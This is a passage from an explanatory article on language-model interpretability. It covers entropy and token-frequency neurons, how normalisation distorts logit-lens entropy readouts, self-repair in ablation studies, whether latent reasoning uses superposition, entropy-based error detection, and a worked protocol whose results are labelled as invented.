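Real networks do something very similar to halving the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes in detail entropy neurons, the last-layer neurons that change a model's confidence by increasing the norm of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

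For example, suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding can read has length 3, and an entropy neuron extends the ignored part from 4 to about 9.5. The length of the whole vector then doubles from 5 to 10, so the final normalisation halves all the logits.

The study tested this explanation by setting each neuron to its average value, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale held fixed. For randomly chosen neurons, the model's loss changed by about the same amount either way. For entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the scale held fixed, so most of their effect comes through normalisation. The study found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

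In a second test, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaced the variable scale in GPT-2 Medium's normalisation with a constant and briefly retrained the model. Removing the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. The retrained model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. According to the paper, disabling the entropy neurons is probably only part of the reason.

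An entropy neuron can still respond to the text. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes much more certain of the next token, and one entropy neuron counteracts this. Limiting the neuron's activation during the repetition to its earlier average reduced the output entropy by up to 70%. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition also made the neuron less active. The neuron's effect on entropy therefore reflects a computation about how confident the prediction should be, rather than which token comes next.

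Some evidence suggests that entropy neurons affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Setting the entropy neurons to their average values made models switch between relying on the prompt and relying on their training more often than doing the same to random sets of neurons. If the models always chose the top token, rescaling alone could not cause these switches, and in that case the neurons must also have affected individual logits.

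Differences in confidence between models may have other causes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models had largely the same entropy neurons before and after further training, and concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. This conclusion is too strong because the comparison uses only the neurons' weights, and the same neuron could be more active in one model than in the other.

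The study of confidence regulation also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons can change entropy without adding any information about the sentence. Suppose *tea* makes up half of all last words, *coffee* a quarter, and *water* and *milk* an eighth each. A model that gives every word 25% has an entropy of 2 bits. If a neuron adds the logarithm of each word's frequency to that word's logit, the probabilities match the words' overall frequencies, and the entropy falls to 1.75 bits.

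The effect can also go the other way. In Pythia-410M, one token frequency neuron lowers the logits of common tokens, which makes the output less certain and brings it closer to the overall token frequencies. According to the study, this happens because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur.

### Growth of the residual stream

The study looked for both types of neuron only in the last layer, but any block that lengthens the residual stream in directions the unembedding ignores has a similar effect on readouts. In GPT-2 XL, the stream gets about 4.5% longer with each layer through most of the network, making it almost five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. One plausible reason is that a layer can more easily outweigh what earlier layers have written, by making larger additions, than cancel it exactly.

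Without normalisation, this growth alone would make readouts look more certain at later layers. Normalisation removes the effect of the length of $h$, since $\mathrm{Norm}(c\,h)=\mathrm{Norm}(h)$ for any positive $c$, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

However, normalisation does not preserve the size of what earlier layers wrote. Suppose an early layer writes the vector that produces logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and later layers make the stream five times as long by adding only to directions the unembedding ignores. After normalisation, the logits are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the entropy rises to 1.37 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. The later layers have added no new candidates, but the rise in entropy would look as if they had expanded the set.

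Normalisation also makes it hard to tell which component changed the entropy, because each component's effect on the logits then depends on all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared two estimates of how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes directly to the logit of the correct token. One treats the normalisation scale as fixed, as researchers often do for convenience, and the other lets it adjust. On average, the estimates differed by about half the size of the true effect.

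Researchers can at least check that they have applied normalisation correctly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* applies it once and verifies on every prompt that the last layer's readout equals the model's output. This check helps because some software returns the last layer's vector already normalised, and normalising it again would distort the readout.

### What separable profiles show

Ali and colleagues' classifier could identify a model's task from its entropy profiles, but the profiles may have differed because of the kind of text the model wrote or the wording of the prompts.

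The experiment used two instructions for each task to try to control for wording, such as "How many words are in the story?" and "Count the number of words in the story." But a random split would normally put both instructions in both the training and test data, so the classifier could learn each instruction's typical profiles. Shuffling the words of some stories did not solve this problem because it left the instructions intact. Training the classifier on one instruction and testing it on the other would be a better control.

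Another possible explanation is the mix of easy and hard tokens in the output. Suppose that at some middle layer, a model's readout entropy is 2 bits for easily predicted tokens and 8 bits for the rest, whatever the task. If 80% of the tokens are easy in one task and 40% in another, the average entropies are 3.2 and 5.6 bits. A classifier could separate the tasks almost perfectly, although the model processes each type of token the same way in both. The same objection applies to comparisons of poems, scientific pieces and chat logs, since line breaks and speakers' names are far more common in some of these than in others. To rule out this explanation, researchers could require the same kind of answer in every task, such as "yes" or "no", or compare only tokens that are equally easy to predict.

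Differences in entropy between model families may partly reflect vocabulary size. The highest possible entropy is 15.6 bits for GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, and 17.0 bits for recent Llama models, which have 128,256. Ali and colleagues standardise the entropy profiles to reduce differences in scale, but do not test how much of the separation between families comes from vocabulary size.

Their test on right and wrong answers compares the classifier with a baseline that guesses according to the proportion of correct answers, but not with one that uses the model's final confidence. The classifier's modest success could therefore come entirely from the last layer. The result also depended on the prompt. For the Llama model, the AUC was 74% when the prompt contained just the question and its options, but 67% when it also included an instruction to reply only with the correct option.

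### What damage from skipping a layer shows

Ali and colleagues found that skipping the layers with the largest rises in entropy reduced accuracy, but this did not show that the rises themselves mattered.

The damage can also misrepresent how much a layer contributes, because later components respond to its absence, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. If a researcher deletes the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, which understates the early component's direct contribution of $x$.

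Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such responses are a permanent feature of the network, not a reaction to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the total effect on the verdict. They gradually moved these neurons' activations from the values for the true statement to those for a matching false one, and vice versa, instead of deleting the neurons. They then measured how the contributions of later components changed.

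Of the 81 later components these neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably. Their contributions changed almost linearly, and lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at two others fairly well. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, which opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally pushed against the right verdict but supported it once the researchers reversed the signal strongly enough.

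Deletion therefore tests only one point on the line, often an arbitrary one. Setting a neuron to zero may weaken the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. The straight-line pattern may not extend to whole layers, since Ahmad and colleagues studied individual components and found that responses levelled off beyond the normal range of activations. But their results are a good reason not to treat the drop in accuracy after deleting a layer as a measure of what that layer does.

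A more direct test of entropy's role would replace a layer's vector with one from another question with the same readout entropy but a different answer. If the model then gives the other question's answer, the vector's content affects the output in a way that its entropy does not measure.

### A test case: reasoning in superposition

Research on latent reasoning shows how much we can conclude from low readout entropy. Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps as text. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes itself vectors that need not correspond to any single token. Soft Thinking, for instance, takes the most likely next tokens and averages their embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for them), weighted by probability. Some researchers believe this lets the model explore several possible solutions at once, which is called superposition.

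Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether this happens. They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on the MATH500 problems with both Soft Thinking and ordinary text, and measured readout entropy at five layers. The two entropy profiles were nearly identical, high until the middle layers and close to zero at the end. They argue that superposition should have kept entropy higher under Soft Thinking.

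A comparison of readout entropies is weak evidence on its own, because two readouts can have the same entropy and favour different tokens. Readout entropy also measures uncertainty only about the next token. If a model could still produce any of three solutions to an equation, and all three begin with "First", readout entropy could be close to zero.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore replaced one averaged vector at a time with the embedding of its most likely token and compared the readouts directly. The KL divergence was at most about 0.1, and the residual-stream vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This is better evidence because it compares the content of the predictions. However, the averaged vectors were barely mixtures. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, the same as a mixture of 95.5% one token and 4.5% another. Such a small change in the input should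 have little effect whether or not the model can use superposition.

To address this, they also mixed 3, 10 or 15 tokens in equal proportions. In the middle layers, the readouts were still close to those for the most likely token alone. But with three equally weighted tokens, accuracy on MATH500 was 94.0%, compared with 97.1% for ordinary text, and the solutions were about 25% longer. The mixtures evidently changed the model's reasoning in ways that were hardly visible in the readouts.

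Another experiment compared Pythia-1B with a version that had random weights. When the input was an equal mixture of random tokens, the trained model's readout entropy fell sharply in the last layers, while the random model's stayed near the maximum. The researchers conclude that training to predict the next token makes models commit to one token and lose the superposition. The control does show that training causes the low entropy. But trained models' entropy also falls in the last layers on ordinary tokens, so the fall is not specific to mixtures and doesn't show that the model has discarded any of their content. The researchers' formula for the logit lens also omits the final normalisation. If their code does too, growth in the norm of the residual stream could account for part of the fall.

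Their strongest evidence comes from measuring accuracy rather than entropy. They studied Coconut, a method that trains a model to take latent steps, in which it reuses its last layer's vector as its next input. They measured accuracy on logic puzzles that require following a chain of relationships, then removed the latent steps and measured it again.

| Model | Training | Accuracy with latent steps | Accuracy without |
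|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Finetuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | Finetuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Finetuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2-layer model | From scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 8-layer model | From scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12-layer model | From scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The finetuned models did not need their latent steps. GPT-2's low readout entropy at these steps is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with the model using the steps to follow a single chain of reasoning.

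The models trained from scratch did rely on their latent steps. Their readouts also divided probability between the correct next step and other possible steps, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues interpret as a sign of superposition. Removing the steps shows that they matter, but not that the model uses the alternatives they seem to contain. Researchers could test that by taking a latent vector, removing an alternative that leads to the solution, and checking whether the final answer changes. The two halves of the table are also hard to compare. For the finetuned models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. They probably scored the other models differently, since 13.8% would be far below chance on that measure.

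### Prediction without explanation

Entropy can still be useful when it does not explain the computation. Calculating it takes little compute and does not require knowing the right answers, although training a detector on it does require labelled examples. Yang and colleagues' TriLens detector identifies hallucinations from entropy profiles, but they describe entropy only as a "diagnostic correlate" of the errors. A single detector trained on all four of their benchmarks had an average AUC only 1.4 percentage points lower than that of detectors trained separately for each one.

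They also compared these entropies with a measure of how far each layer's readout is from the final output. Entropy detected errors better on every benchmark. Its AUC was 91% against 76% on HaluEval, and 89% against 87% on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues explain that on HaluEval, the intermediate readouts agreed with the final output whether the answer was right or wrong. A measure that follows the content of a prediction more closely can therefore be worse at detecting mistakes.

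Entropy can also help to speed up a model. *ConfLayers* (2026) gives each layer a confidence score of

$$1-\frac{H}{\log|\mathcal{V}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and uses the scores to decide which layers to skip. The model drafts text with the remaining layers and then checks the draft with all of them. If the scores are misleading, the model wastes time on poor drafts, but the full model can still reject them.

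Using entropy to predict errors or save time requires evidence that it does so on new data. A claim about how the network reaches its answers needs further tests.

### A protocol for testing a claim about computation

Suppose a researcher finds that readout entropy falls below 1 bit at layer 18 on easy arithmetic problems and at layer 24 on hard ones. The researcher suspects that the model needs six more layers to work out the hard answers. The table lists checks on this explanation in order, with invented results.

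| Check | Invented result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the last readout with the model's output | They are identical | The normalisation is correct |
| Measure cross-entropy on the right answer and KL divergence from the final output | Both fall at the same layers as entropy | The readouts move towards the right answer and do not just become sharper |
| Repeat with a tuned lens | Entropy falls at layers 16 and 20 | Two of the six layers depended on the decoder |
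| Repeat with random weights | Entropy does not fall | The fall depends on training |
| Shuffle the words and numbers in each problem | Entropy falls at the same layer for both groups | The gap depends on the problems making sense |
| Compare easy and hard problems with equal final confidence | The gap shrinks to two layers | Half of the remaining gap came from lower confidence on hard problems |
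| Patch the vector at the answer position | The answer changes from layer 17 on easy problems and from layer 19 on hard ones | The model settles on its answer about two layers later on hard problems |

A fall in entropy without a fall in either cross-entropy or KL divergence would suggest that the model had only become more confident.

A network with entirely random weights is a weak control, because it will lack almost any pattern that training produces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more specific alternatives, including partly trained models and networks in which only one block has random weights. In this example, randomizing one block would show whether the fall depends on what that block learned. The shuffled problems should keep the same tokens and require the same kind of answer, so that they differ from the originals only in whether they make sense.

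Harder problems usually leave a model less certain, and an entropy profile that ends higher will often cross any fixed threshold at a later layer. To control for this, the researcher could pair each hard problem with an easy one on which the model gives its answer about the same probability. This matching may leave mostly the easiest of the hard problems, so the researcher should report how many pairs remain.

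In the patching step, the researcher copies the vector at the answer position from one problem into another of the same difficulty. The two problems should have different answers but similar readout entropy at that layer, so that a difference in confidence can't explain a change in the answer. Copied vectors also come from real runs, whereas setting activations to zero can push them outside their normal range. The earliest layer at which the copied answer reliably replaces the original shows when the vector at that position determines the answer.

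In this invented case, the researcher could claim a delay of about two layers on hard problems instead of six. To find out what the model computes in those two layers, the researcher would have to hypothesize what the intermediate results are, such as a carried digit, and patch those too.
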